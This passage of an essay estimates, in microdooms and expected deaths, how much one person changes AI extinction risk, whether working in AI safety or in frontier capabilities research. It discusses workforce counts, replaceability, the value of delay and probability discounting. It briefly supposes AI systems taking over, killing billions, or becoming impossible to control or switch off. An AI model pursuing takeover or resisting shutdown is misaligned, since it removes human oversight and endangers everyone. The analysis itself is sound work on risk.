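The estimates so far assume that everyone in the field has the same impact. Another model keeps the field at 350 people but assumes that 10% of them have 90% of the impact. It sets the field's total reduction in risk at 10 percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms, and divides it among them using a Pareto distribution, which is often used to model incomes because a few people earn much more than the rest.

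| Position in the field | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 14 |
| Median | 31 |
| 70th percentile | 61 |
| 80th percentile | 106 |
| 90th percentile | 269 |
| Mean | 286 |

The mean is higher than the 90th percentile, so more than nine in ten people in the field contribute less than the average. However, the upper rows are sensitive to the choice of curve. A Pareto curve with an exact 90/10 split has a 90th percentile of about 118 microdooms and a median of about 25, so the published figures probably come from a simulation with an even more unequal curve.

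The split can also be calculated without a curve. The top 35 people share 90,000 microdooms, or about 2,570 each. The other 315 share 10,000, or about 32 each.

A person choosing a career has to decide which of these numbers applies to her. If she knows nothing about her likely place in the field, her expected impact is the mean, because she has a one in ten chance of being among the people who do most of the work. Usually she has some evidence, such as a strong publication record, which makes a place near the top more likely, or several failed applications, which make it less likely. Employers also try to hire the best candidates first, so the next person they hire may well be below the average of those already there.

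All the figures in this model are shares of a total, not marginal effects. Without the top 35 people, somebody else might have had the same ideas a year later.

### How many people work on AI safety now?

The field has grown well beyond 350 people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's count for 2022 was 400.

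The author describes the count as an intuitive guess based on each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published research. It includes only people at organisations that focus on safety or have teams that do, so it misses company staff who spend part of their time on safety and academics who work on it without using the label. One reader noticed that the author had revised the figures for earlier years upwards and suggested that the true technical count might be 50 to 100% higher. That would bring the total to between 1,400 and 1,700.

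A separate count of four large AI companies found more safety staff than the 2025 analysis did. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The 2025 analysis has only 105 at the first three companies and none at xAI. Glass.ai used a broader definition, which included security staff, temporary fellows and people trying to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called its estimates too low, though none would provide its own figure.

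These numbers are also out of date. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found that the technical workforce was growing by about 21% a year and the non-technical workforce by about 30%. Another year at those rates would bring the total to nearly 1,400, or to between 1,700 and 2,100 if the technical count was as far off as the reader suspected. A reasonable range for late 2026 is therefore 1,100 to 2,000 people.

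Putting those numbers into the logarithmic model, with its other inputs unchanged, gives much smaller effects for one more person:

| People in the field | Total reduction in risk | Average share (microdooms) | Marginal effect (microdooms) | Expected lives saved by one more person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 10.2 points | 291 | 49 | 400,000 |
| 1,100 | 12.2 points | 111 | 16 | 130,000 |
| 2,000 | 13.2 points | 66 | 9 | 71,000 |

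Tripling the workforce cuts the effect of the next person by about two thirds, even though the field as a whole achieves more. At 1,100 people, the average person's share of the field's total effect is seven times the effect of adding one more person.

These figures change again if the 90/10 split applies to the difference newcomers make as well as to the credit for past work. In a field of 1,100 people, a newcomer who turns out to be in the top tenth would then avert about 140 microdooms on average, or 1.2 million expected deaths. One who turns out to be in the other nine tenths would avert about 1.8, or 14,000 expected deaths. The 16 microdooms in the table is the average across both groups, and few people would have an effect close to it.

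### What the career replaces, and how long it lasts

A new safety worker may take a place that someone else would have filled, because money, jobs and experienced supervisors are limited. Training fellowships for safety work were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than the whole field employed a year earlier. If the next applicant would have done the job 80% as well, and would leave the field if rejected, hiring the new worker averts about 3 microdooms rather than 16. Her effect is larger if she starts an organisation that creates new jobs, or has skills that employers can't find elsewhere.

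Speaking of a "career" also assumes that a person has several decades to affect the outcome. Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, tells listeners to a careers podcast that humanity could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, after which nobody could control or switch off the most capable systems. She admits that there may be more time. If she is right about the shorter period, a person who switches to safety work now has only a year or so to make a difference.

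The logarithmic model uses the number of people in the field, regardless of how long they work. It could use person-years instead, if the risk depends on the total safety work done. Suppose the field will have put in 7,000 person-years by the point of no return, and each doubling of this total lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points. Someone who works for the last 18 months before that point averts about 4 microdooms, or roughly 30,000 expected deaths. That is less than a newcomer averts in the headcount version, because so much of the work is already done when she arrives. She might avert more if the last months matter most, for example because researchers can then test the systems that actually pose the danger.

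### Which inputs are guesses

The size of the workforce is the only input that anyone has tried to count, and plausible counts differ by a factor of two. Nobody knows how many people would be ideal, how much of the risk safety work could remove, or whether the benefit grows logarithmically with the workforce. Bressler could fit his curve to studies of how many people die at different temperatures, but there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how the risk changes with the number of people working to prevent it.

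The most important uncertainty is probably how much a full-sized field could reduce the risk. If it could lower the risk by 1 percentage point instead of 20, one more person in a workforce of 1,100 would avert only 0.8 microdooms, a twentieth of the figure in the table. That person would still save about 6,500 lives in expectation, because the population at risk is so large.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain for some safety work. Research that makes AI systems appear safe could encourage companies to release them too early. Researchers may publish ideas that help others build more powerful systems, and warnings about AI may attract people to the companies building it. If a project has a 70% chance of averting 20 microdooms and a 30% chance of adding 10, its expected effect is:

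0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 microdooms averted

If the two chances were reversed, the same project would avert 6 − 7 = −1 microdoom, so it would add one. Each microdoom added causes 8,200 expected deaths, the same number that averting one prevents, so the same method can be used for people whose main job is to make AI more powerful. This requires estimating how much risk their work adds in total, how many people contribute to that work, and how much of the risk would remain if one of them left.

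## One employee of a frontier AI company

Jacob Coxon worked on capabilities, meaning research or engineering that makes AI systems more powerful. He spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. A person in a job like his may add microdooms instead of averting them. Fortune (2026) reported that his resignation post of 8 September 2026 drew more than 150 million views within two days.

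### A million deaths in expectation

In September 2024 the leader of a safety research group at Anthropic published *The Checklist*, an essay on what the company would have to achieve for advanced AI to go well. One commenter on the essay suspected that Anthropic was responsible for more than a million deaths of people now alive, "in expectation". Asked how, the commenter said that Anthropic might build AI systems that kill billions of people while taking over. The commenter added that thieves might steal Anthropic's methods and build such systems, or steal a finished model and use it in a huge war.

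Anthropic would cause a million expected deaths by raising the probability of extinction by only 0.012 percentage points, or 122 microdooms, because a million people are one 8,200th of the world's population. For someone who puts the total risk at 10%, that means attributing one part in 820 of it to Anthropic. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* puts the company's headcount at about 5,300, more than five times what it was at the end of 2024. Anthropic therefore had fewer than 1,060 employees at the end of 2024, and a million deaths would have been more than 940 for each of them.

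Another commenter replied that this was a familiar puzzle for anyone who objects to risking harm, since nearly everything people do might harm somebody. The commenter later added that most Anthropic employees would only be taking part in a process that might cause deaths, not causing them.

That doesn't determine the expected harm, whatever it means for blame. Someone who only takes part in the process might bring a dangerous system forward by a month, or not at all.

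### How likely insiders think extinction is

Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. According to Axios, Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. That possible motive is a reason for caution about official statements, but it doesn't explain well why a researcher would resign and call his former employers irresponsible.

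Sceptics such as Cal Newport would presumably put the risk near zero. Among people who give a number, a lower figure comes from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The survey predates today's systems, so it is weak evidence of what the same researchers would answer now.

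When the survey asked specifically about humans losing control of AI, the typical answer rose to 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it should not be more likely than all of them together. The wording seems to have doubled the answer, which suggests that people don't hold these numbers very firmly.

### Dividing the risk among the contributors

Ten per cent of 8.2 billion people is 820 million expected deaths. The average share depends on how many people contribute to the risk:

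| Contributors | Share each at 10% risk | Share each at 5% risk | Share each at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 82,000 deaths | 41,000 | 8,200 |
| 100,000 | 8,200 | 4,100 | 820 |
| 1 million | 820 | 410 | 82 |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has counted the contributors. Ten thousand is roughly the number of researchers and engineers at the leading companies. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). About 3,000 of them, or 56%, are technical staff, based on the percentage in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Three or four companies with that many technical staff would employ about 10,000 in total.

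A count of 100,000 people might also include the companies' other staff and the people who design chips, manufacture them and build data centres. A count of a million would also include investors and some of the paying users, whose money helps fund the next model.

Including users makes equal shares hard to defend. Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September was $6.6 million per employee, which is what about 27,500 people paying $20 a month would spend in a year. One of those subscribers surely contributes less than a pre-training researcher. Adding a million subscribers to the list would also cut the researcher's share enormously, although her work and its effects would be the same.

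Contributions vary a lot among researchers too. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that led to ChatGPT. If 1,000 of the 10,000 contributors account for 90% of the risk, the split one model uses for safety workers, they average 738,000 expected deaths each, and the other 9,000 average about 9,100.

The 10% also covers a decade, and many of the people who will build the systems of 2035 have not started work yet. We can account for this by dividing the expected deaths by the total years worked. If 10,000 people work throughout the decade, they work 100,000 person-years, and each year's share is 8,200 expected deaths. If the workforce averages 30,000, each year's share is about 2,700.

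These figures don't measure how many deaths a person would prevent by leaving. Even if all 10,000 people left, others would probably take up the work eventually, so the risk would fall by less than 10 points.

### What one year of work adds

The marginal estimate starts from the time that one person's work saves. Suppose 10,000 people contribute equally to progress at the frontier and one of them stops for a year. The field then does 9,999 ten-thousandths of the work it would have done, and ends the year about 53 minutes behind. Suppose also that delaying progress by a full year would cut the probability of extinction by one percentage point. Her year of work then adds:

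1/10,000 of a year × 1 percentage point per year = 0.0001 percentage points = 1 microdoom

That is 8,200 expected deaths, or 820 if a replacement would have done 90% of the same work. A researcher who stays for three years adds three times as many if the inputs stay the same.

The figure of 8,200 happens to equal the average share for one person-year when 10,000 people work for a decade. The match comes from the round numbers, since ten points of risk over ten years is one point a year, so neither method confirms the other.

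The calculation assumes that everyone working on AI contributes equally, that extinction would kill everyone, and that progress is proportional to the number of people working on it. But frontier companies also need chips, and an additional researcher may spend part of her time waiting to use them. If progress grew with the square root of the workforce, she would bring it forward by about 26 minutes, and her expected harm would be 4,100 deaths if nobody else would have taken her job.

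The calculation also treats all frontier AI companies as one project. If Anthropic fell 53 minutes behind but another company released an equally dangerous system on the original date, the delay would save no lives.

A researcher's influence can also reach well beyond her employer. In *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, collected the views of 11 experts. One objected especially to publishing new methods, releasing models openly and showing off exciting results, all of which help competitors and draw more people into the field. An average researcher whose work stays inside one company can bring the frontier forward by at most about 53 minutes in a year, but a single idea that every company copies could bring it forward by weeks.

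### What a year's delay is worth

The one percentage point is the most important input and the hardest to support. Another of the 80,000 Hours experts gave an example of how time could matter. In this hypothetical, a problem in AI safety would take 20 years to solve without artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level abilities across the board, but only ten years with such a system to study, and somebody would destroy the world with AGI five years after humanity built it.

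In that example, the five years after AGI are enough to solve half the problem, but the other half takes ten years of work before AGI arrives. One more year would therefore prevent extinction if AGI is nine and a half years away, but would not change the outcome if it is three years away.

Nobody knows how late the safety research will be, so the value of a small delay has to be averaged over the possibilities, as in the chicken market. If the 10% risk consists entirely of futures in which safety research finishes up to ten years too late, with every lag equally likely, a year's delay would save a tenth of those futures and cut the risk by one percentage point. A delay of 53 minutes would save about one ten-thousandth as many futures as a year's delay.

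If the total risk is 5%, this reasoning gives half a percentage point for a year's delay and 4,100 expected deaths for a researcher's year of work. If the risk is 10% but the research could be up to 50 years late, it gives 0.2 percentage points and 1,640 expected deaths. All of these figures assume that safety research would continue at full speed during the delay. It might slow down too, because some of it has to be done on the most capable models.

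People who argue about the pace of AI sometimes calculate how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 600 million people alive today will probably die within ten years, or roughly 0.7% of the population a year. Someone who thinks advanced AI would end disease and ageing could therefore reject a one-year delay unless it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points.

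Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved to Anthropic in November 2025, thinks that even a person who cares only about people now alive would probably do better with a delay of at least a few years. If AI would prevent all those ordinary deaths, his view implies that each year of the delay cuts the risk by more than 0.7 points on average. If AI would prevent fewer of them, a smaller cut would justify the same delay. His view is therefore compatible with both the one-point assumption and a much lower figure.

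The 80,000 Hours experts disagreed about whether faster progress is harmful on balance. One said that if AGI comes sooner, fewer companies may be able to build it. Another suggested that heavy spending now could leave less room for a sudden jump in spending later, when the systems are more dangerous. The value of a delay could therefore be well below one point, or even negative.

The next table gives the expected deaths from one year of work for different values of a year's delay and different degrees of replaceability:

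| A year's delay cuts the risk by | No replacement | Replacement does 90% of the work | Replacement does 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 8,200 | 820 | 82 |
| 0.1 points | 820 | 82 | 8.2 |
| 0.01 points | 82 | 8.2 | 0.8 |

### Who would do the work instead

Coxon asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Marks similarly said that the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would get ahead. The equivalent argument for a single employee is that somebody else would do her job. One of the 80,000 Hours experts argued that the incentives for capabilities work far outweigh the contribution of people who follow the organisation's advice.

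The 90% in the sum is a guess, with some evidence for and against it. Anthropic's personnel costs average over $322,000 per employee per quarter, about two-thirds of that in stock, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. A company offering that much can probably fill most vacancies quickly, but it would have little reason to pay so much if the next applicant were nearly as good.

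Hiring a replacement can open a vacancy at another company. If Anthropic hires the replacement from OpenAI, OpenAI may fill the vacancy with someone from Google. The chain ends when a company leaves a job empty or hires someone from outside the frontier companies. With an outside hire, the field as a whole has exchanged the person who resigned for a newcomer, who may be much less experienced than anyone else in the chain. An employee who looks only at her own successor can therefore underestimate the difference her leaving makes.

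Anthropic might also leave the job unfilled and rely more on AI. According to Financial Express, about a third of its machine learning managers told the company they were hiring less because of AI. The share of junior employees among its technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%.

Companies would find it harder to replace many people at once. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development, Nolan reports. If 1,300 of the 10,000 contributors stopped work for a year and nobody replaced them, the field would fall about 47 days behind. If a year's delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, this would prevent 10.7 million expected deaths. That is 8,200 per person, ten times the figure for someone who leaves alone and whose replacement does 90% of her work.

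### Strengthening the company

Carlsmith argues that, as a first approximation, an employee should expect to help her institution move further in the direction it is already going. If the institution does harm on balance, she should expect to do harm too.

A rough estimate based on his argument compares a world with Anthropic to one without it and divides the difference in expected deaths by the number of employees. If the company's existence raises the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it causes 8.2 million expected deaths, or about 1,500 for each of its 5,300 employees. If it lowers the probability by the same amount, each employee saves about 1,500 lives in expectation. This average still assumes that employees contribute equally and that the company's effect grows in proportion to its staff.

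Carlsmith believes that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that this comparison has to include what the company's staff would otherwise do, since many of them might do safety work elsewhere. He also believes Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it. Both beliefs can be true if Anthropic's competitors would be even more dangerous without it.

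Carlsmith allows exceptions to his default, since a person's own work may push in a better direction than their institution does. He knows safety researchers whose work he considers good, though he has more doubts about their employers than about Anthropic. He thinks people have to judge such cases one at a time and allow for their own biases. He could be an exception himself, because he took the job to help design the document that describes how Anthropic's AI system, Claude, should behave.

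A pre-training researcher can't easily use the same exception, because her work is a large part of the company's direction. Whether she adds or removes expected deaths depends mostly on whether Anthropic does. Samin says in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that dozens of people do capabilities work at Anthropic because they think the world is better off with the company at the frontier, and that they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He thinks they are wrong about Anthropic. If he is right, they are increasing the risk they hoped to reduce, by an amount that depends on how easily the company could have replaced them.

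### When AI does much of the work

All these calculations divide the work among people, but AI systems now do much of it. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. By September the share was above 90%, according to Rai's account of the company's filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic also says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

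*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little help, worked about six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the company's research organisations the ratio was 19 to one. Neither hours nor lines of code measure how much someone contributes to a more powerful model. For example, an agent may spend all night on an experiment that a good researcher would have skipped.

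Agents do this work because people built them and gave them tasks, so an estimate of human contributions has to assign the agents' part to those people. Dividing by the number of people gives an average share of 82,000 expected deaths at Anthropic's research organisations, whereas counting an agent's hour as equal to a person's would cut that to a twentieth, or 4,100. If AI eventually allowed 5,000 people to do what 10,000 do now, the average share per person would double from 82,000 to 164,000.

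How a researcher's agents affect the marginal estimate depends on what happens to them when she leaves. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If her agents can do nothing useful without her, the field loses their work as well as hers. Their combined work is still one ten-thousandth of the total if all contributors have equal numbers of agents, so her expected harm without a replacement remains 8,200 deaths.

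If her colleagues can take over her agents without neglecting their own, the field loses only her hours. With 19 agent hours for each of hers, and all hours counted equally, her share is a twentieth of their combined work, which lowers her expected harm to 410 deaths. The bottleneck makes this less likely for now, but it could become more likely as agents need less supervision.

Anthropic also describes a feedback loop in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. A small contribution today could then lead to a growing gain in capability at later dates, but the time saved would not necessarily grow. If the speed of progress depends only on how capable current systems are, reaching today's level 53 minutes sooner means reaching every later level 53 minutes sooner. If progress also has to wait for new chips and data centres that her work does not speed up, later levels will arrive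 less than 53 minutes sooner.

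## Which objections carry over from emissions to AI

Philosophers developed most of the objections to per-person estimates with cars, chickens and T-shirts in mind. The estimate for a capabilities researcher is 8,200 expected deaths from a year of work, assuming that nobody would have replaced her and that a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Some of the objections weaken this estimate only slightly, but others weaken it much more than they weaken the estimates for an average American's emissions.

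### Naming the victims and finding the cause

Nobody can identify a person whom one American's emissions will kill. If AI caused human extinction, the victims would be identifiable because everyone would be one, but it would still be very hard to show that one researcher's work had caused it.

AI research leaves better records than CO2 emissions do. A CO2 molecule from a car exhaust is identical to one from a power station, whereas a company can usually look up who wrote a piece of code or ran an experiment. After a smaller disaster, investigators might establish that the system responsible used a certain researcher's method, and so that she had taken part. To find out whether she had made a difference, they would also need to know what her company and its competitors would have built without her.

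Climate researchers avoid the same problem by estimating totals, as the Scarborough study did. The AI calculation takes much the same approach, converting a year of research into 53 minutes of progress and then into a change in the probability of extinction. Nobody has measured either conversion, so the AI figure is much less reliable, but that is no reason to set the harm at zero.

The objection that the effect is too small to notice also fails in both cases. The harm at stake is death, even though nobody would notice the warming from one person's emissions or a 53-minute change in the pace of research.

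### Other people's choices

The harm from both emissions and AI research depends on what other people do later. Cullity compares emitting with making noise in a city. Noise makes aggressive people more violent, so a noisy person has a small chance of triggering an assault. He thinks the assailant bears most of the responsibility, and that this affects how much we can reasonably ask of the noisy person. But the chance of an assault is the same whoever is to blame.

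The chance that other people will step in lowers the expected harm, but Cullity leaves it out of his climate figure. He notes that his emissions would do all the harm he calculates only if governments kept failing to deal with climate change for another 1,000 years. People who know about the threat can also protect themselves.

The possibility of rescue affects the AI figure less than the emissions figure. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% has presumably already allowed for the chance that governments will intervene or that companies will decide not to release a dangerous system, so subtracting that chance again would count it twice.

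The objection that somebody else would do the same thing anyway is much stronger for AI research than for emissions. Emissions add up, so two drivers who each emit 14 kg of CO2 put 28 kg into the atmosphere, but when two researchers discover the same method, the first discovery only gives the field that method sooner. A driver who stays at home may make petrol slightly cheaper and so lead others to burn more, but this is unlikely to cancel the whole reduction. If a researcher leaves, a good enough replacement could cancel nearly all of the difference that leaving makes.

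### One threshold instead of many

The three-question test from the chicken case shows why the AI estimate is more fragile than the emissions one. Harm from CO2 probably rises fairly smoothly, but the harm from extinction comes in a single jump. The AI estimate therefore depends on people's uncertainty about how close that jump is, and on whether anything absorbs small changes in timing.

Bringing dangerous systems forward by 53 minutes matters only if safety research would have finished during those 53 minutes. If a researcher learned that safety research was running at least a year late, she would know that her 53 minutes made no difference, like Kagan's customer who knows that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken. No single discovery could show that one person's lifetime emissions make no difference. Even if someone learned that a particular ice sheet was bound to collapse, their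 emissions would still add to deaths from heat, floods and disease elsewhere.

A higher probability of extinction always raises the average share, but it doesn't always raise the marginal estimate. A person who is certain that AI will kill everyone, because safety research needs another 30 years and dangerous systems are two years away, should think that one researcher's 53 minutes do almost no harm. Someone who expects safety research to be finished at about the time dangerous systems arrive should estimate a larger marginal effect.

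There may also be buffers. If a company plans to train its next model when a data centre opens in March, a method that is ready 53 minutes sooner still won't be used until March. The buffer would be incomplete, because her work might make the March model more capable without making it arrive earlier.

The direction of the effect is also less certain for AI. Bressler's negative estimates would probably disappear if he counted more causes of death, but the 80,000 Hours experts disagreed about whether faster AI progress is harmful. We can't tell which of them is right from the size of the estimate.

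### The same expected deaths with a different spread

Suppose a million average Americans each cause 0.17 expected deaths, the lower of Bressler's 2025 figures. Together they cause 170,000 expected deaths. If the deaths are separate events, chance alone would rarely move the actual total by more than 1,000 either way. The true rate per tonne may be quite different from Bressler's, but the total will still be close to that rate multiplied by the group's emissions.

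Suppose 100,000 AI researchers each add a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Together they cause 820 million expected deaths, or 8,200 each, but there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that all 8.2 billion people do. Averaging over more emitters brings the actual deaths per person closer to the expected number, but averaging over more researchers doesn't, because they all share one outcome.

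Expected value doesn't reflect this difference. *Expected Value Fanaticism* compares a charity that is certain to save one person with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second ranks higher because it saves ten lives in expectation, although it will probably save nobody. It would rank equal to a charity that was certain to save ten.

One argument for using expected value is that the average result over many gambles is very likely to be close to it. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that this depends on which gambles come up. The argument works quite well for emissions, where millions of people each add a small risk to many others, but badly for extinction, because nobody is left to take the next gamble.

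Another argument for maximising expected utility does not depend on repeated choices. If a person's preferences satisfy four conditions, including that she never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then she can be described as maximising expected utility, where utility measures how good or bad each outcome is. But she could still treat extinction, with 8.2 billion deaths, as more or less than 8.2 billion times as bad as one death. Kosonen notes that the standard conditions do require some limit on how bad an outcome can be. Counting only people now alive sets such a limit.

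### Ignoring very small chances

People who favour probability discounting think expected value goes wrong when probabilities are tiny. Their standard example is the St. Petersburg game, in which someone flips a coin until it lands on heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected prize is:

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

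This sum has no limit, so someone who maximised expected money would give everything she owned to play once. Yet half of all players win only $2, and about one in 1,000 wins more than $1,024. In another example, Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. He is almost certainly lying, but he can raise his promise until the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

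*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes, because otherwise they can end up poor or close to death pursuing prizes they will almost certainly never receive. According to Kosonen, *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (Smith 2014) defends the weaker view that ignoring such probabilities is rational but not required. The idea goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who wrote that very unlikely cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls".

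Ignoring very small probabilities also fits how people live. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon set the cutoff at one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable men of that age did not worry about. His contemporary Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. Monton suggests a far lower cutoff, one in two quadrillion, and thinks it can reasonably vary from person to person.

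With 8.2 billion people at risk, each cutoff limits how many expected deaths a person can ignore:

| Cutoff | Suggested by | Most expected deaths it can exclude | Excludes a one-in-a-million chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon | 820,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet | 57,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton | 0.000004 | No |

If we ignore probabilities below Buffon's or Condorcet's cutoff, a researcher's 8,200 expected deaths count as zero. An average American's lifetime emissions still count, because they have about a one-in-six chance of killing somebody. Under Monton's cutoff, the most anyone can ignore is about as much harm as two Sunday drives. To fall below that cutoff, the researcher would have to divide her working year into pieces of about four thousandths of a second and assess each one separately.

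### Unlikely outcomes and unlikely differences

Even a high cutoff removes the researcher's harm only if it applies to the change her work makes in the probability of extinction. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% with her work and 9.9999% without it. Extinction is fairly likely in both cases, so a rule that ignores unlikely outcomes doesn't remove her 8,200 expected deaths. Another version, which Kosonen describes in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, ranks the possible outcomes and ignores the very best and the very worst. A 10% chance of extinction is too large to ignore under this rule too, at any of the three cutoffs.

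The rule has to ignore the chance that the researcher makes the difference. Kosonen calls this state discounting. It divides the possibilities into three groups: extinction happens whatever she does, it happens only if she does the work, or it doesn't happen either way. The second has a probability of one in a million, so the rule ignores it.

Kosonen argues that this way of dividing the possibilities is arbitrary. AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, and if we divided them finely enough, each possibility would have a tiny probability, including those in which extinction happens whatever the researcher does. Someone with a large overall chance of making a difference could then ignore all of it, because each possibility that contributes to it would be improbable enough to ignore.

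Grouping possibilities by how good their outcomes are is less arbitrary but can give absurd results. Kosonen imagines two space programmes of equal cost and a cutoff just above 2%. The first has a 3% chance of letting humanity survive for two billion years and a 2% chance of five billion. The second has a 4% chance of two billion years and a 1% chance of five billion. Otherwise humanity lasts one billion years. The programmes differ in only one circumstance, which has a 1% probability. In it, the first gives five billion years and the second gives two, so the first is plainly better. But the rule ignores both chances of five billion years, which fall below the cutoff, and favours the second programme because it has the larger chance of two billion.

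*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) raises a simpler problem. Below the cutoff, people become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one. With Buffon's cutoff, a researcher who adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction counts as doing no more harm than one who adds a one-in-a-billion chance, or than someone whose work has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

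### When 100,000 people ignore the same risk

The most serious problem with discounting small probabilities arises when many people do it. If each of the 100,000 researchers rounds one in a million down to zero, all of them conclude they do no expected harm, although together they create a 10% chance of extinction.

Kosonen makes the same point about preventing a disaster. He imagines an asteroid that is almost certain to hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid, and one will probably succeed if enough try. Trying has a small downside. If every operator therefore ignores the tiny chance of making a difference, nobody tries and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

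Monton and Smith reply that someone who takes the same small risk repeatedly should assess similar choices together, and should not ignore the risk if the total is above the cutoff. This would stop someone from dividing a lifetime's emissions into 90,000 drives and treating each as harmless. But a researcher who works for three years could still ignore her risk, because her total of three in a million is below Buffon's and Condorcet's cutoffs.

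To deal with the 100,000 researchers, a discounter has to assess different people's choices together, which Kosonen calls collective difference-making. This is harder to justify than assessing one person's choices together, since a person can commit herself to a future policy but cannot commit her colleagues. Kosonen considers several possible justifications. A group may have reasons to act that give each member a reason to do her part. Nefsky thinks an act can help to cause an outcome without making a difference to it, as long as it is still open whether enough people will act. Some decision theorists also think a person should treat her choice as evidence of what similar people will choose. A researcher who did this would reason partly as if she were deciding for everyone like her.

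These replies make one person's harm depend strangely on how many others there are. Together, 99 researchers would create a risk of 99 in a million, which is small enough to ignore under Buffon's cutoff. If one more person joined, the total would reach one in 10,000, and each researcher's expected harm would go from zero to 8,200 deaths, although 99 of them were doing the same work as before. It is also unclear who belongs to the group. Kosonen asks whether children, animals, aliens or AI systems would count. For AI development, people would also have to decide whether to include chip designers and paying users.

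Someone who ignores small probabilities could avoid most of this by choosing a much lower cutoff. If all 8.2 billion people alive each ignored a risk just below Monton's cutoff of one in two quadrillion, the combined risk would be at most about four in a million. But the researcher's harm still counts under his cutoff. A cutoff high enough to exclude it would let 100,000 people ignore a combined 10% chance of extinction, unless they assessed their choices together, in which case her harm would count again.

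Discounting small probabilities is more defensible when everyone's chance of making a difference depends on the same unlikely fact. If a million people each pay Pascal's mugger, the probability that any of them gets the happy days is no higher than if only one did, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. Similarly, someone might think AI could cause extinction only if some one-in-a-million theory about intelligence were true. The whole field would then create a risk of at most one in a million, so ignoring each researcher's share would not mean overlooking a larger total risk. But this person would be rejecting the assumption that the 100,000 researchers together create a 10% risk.

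In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), Kosonen argues that discounting tiny probabilities does not undermine longtermism, the view that the far future matters most morally. Her reasoning about groups applies equally well when the only people at risk are those now alive.

### Death records and personal judgements

The difference in evidence is a bigger problem for the AI estimate than discounting is. Carleton and colleagues found a relation between temperature and mortality in death records, and researchers can test it against the next heatwave. Estimates of climate deaths from hunger, disease and war have a much weaker basis. Still, part of the climate estimate comes from counting people who died, while no part of the probability of extinction from AI does.

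In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether long discussion would bring people's judgements closer together. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

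A concerned group and a sceptical group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The final medians still differed by a factor of 167, even though each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

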